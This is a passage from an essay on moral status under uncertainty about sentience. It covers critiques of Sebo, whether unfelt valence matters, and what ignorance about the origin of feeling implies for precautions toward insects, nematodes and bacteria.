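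Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object more sharply to Sebo, who argues that the interests of other creatures might greatly outweigh ours, and then recommends policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming, while we continue to meet our own needs. They compare this to advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. The comparison would be fair if Sebo were sure of his premises, but he treats them only as possibilities. The two critics also disagree with each other about what to conclude. One is tempted to think that humanity does not deserve the priority it usually receives, and the other would rather revise any principle that has this result.

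### Whether only feeling counts

Some traditions reject the assumption made so far, that a creature has moral claims only if it can feel. Birch's zone of reasonable disagreement includes the view that all living things matter and the Indian tradition of ahimsa, or non-violence. Jain ascetics traditionally carry a broom to sweep small creatures out of their way, without requiring evidence that the creatures suffer. Birch allows for such views by presenting the duty to avoid gratuitous suffering as a minimum that people may go beyond.

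Some philosophers also consider whether functional valence is enough for moral status. Birch explains that this view might be attractive if "consciousness" turns out to refer vaguely to several brain processes, with no fact about which is the real one. It would then be unclear which creatures mattered, and one solution would be to say that states with valence matter equally whether or not anyone feels them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong mention a more extreme reason. If nothing is conscious in the relevant sense, as a few philosophers believe, and some things have moral status, then moral status cannot require consciousness.

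On this view, *E. coli* would be a moral patient if its signal counted as valence, whether or not repellents feel bad to it. Birch finds the view hard to accept, because an unconscious machine with similar states would have interests that count as much as those of any creature that feels. The view also makes the calculation about bacteria harder to avoid, because doubt about whether they feel would no longer reduce their total. The weight of each bacterium would have to be below about 10⁻²⁰ by itself. Someone who values life as such can avoid the calculation more easily, because they can respect a creature's life without treating it as a quantity to add to others.

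### What ignorance about the first feeling permits

Nobody knows how feeling began. If we don't know what the first creature to feel was like, we should be less confident about what feeling requires, including whether it requires a brain. A sceptic who for that reason dismisses simple creatures until someone proves that they feel is making the same mistake doctors made when they operated on babies without proper anaesthetic.

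The same ignorance gives us no reason to attribute feeling by default. A sensible estimate of the chance that a bacterium is sentient has to come from evidence about bacteria and about what feeling depends on. Dividing the chances equally among the possibilities doesn't work, because the result depends on how we list them. The chance is 50% if we list only "sentient" and "not sentient", but 75% if we list four possibilities: the bacterium feels both pleasure and pain, only pleasure, only pain, or neither.

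Not knowing whether pain or pleasure came first also affects which precautions make sense. Killing a mealworm quickly protects it from pain if it can feel pain, but if it can feel only pleasure, the harm is losing the rest of its life, which a quick death does not prevent. Birch warns against treating sentience as only the capacity for pain, though he admits there are practical reasons to concentrate on pain.

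Where there is specific evidence of feeling, as with insects, even a moderate chance of it justifies precautions that are easy to take. For nematodes, the most useful step is probably research into what they can learn. For bacteria, nobody has proposed an experiment that both sides would accept, and if bacteria do feel, nobody knows what would make their lives better. A person with pneumonia does know what the illness is doing to her, so she can take antibiotics without claiming to know that bacteria feel nothing.
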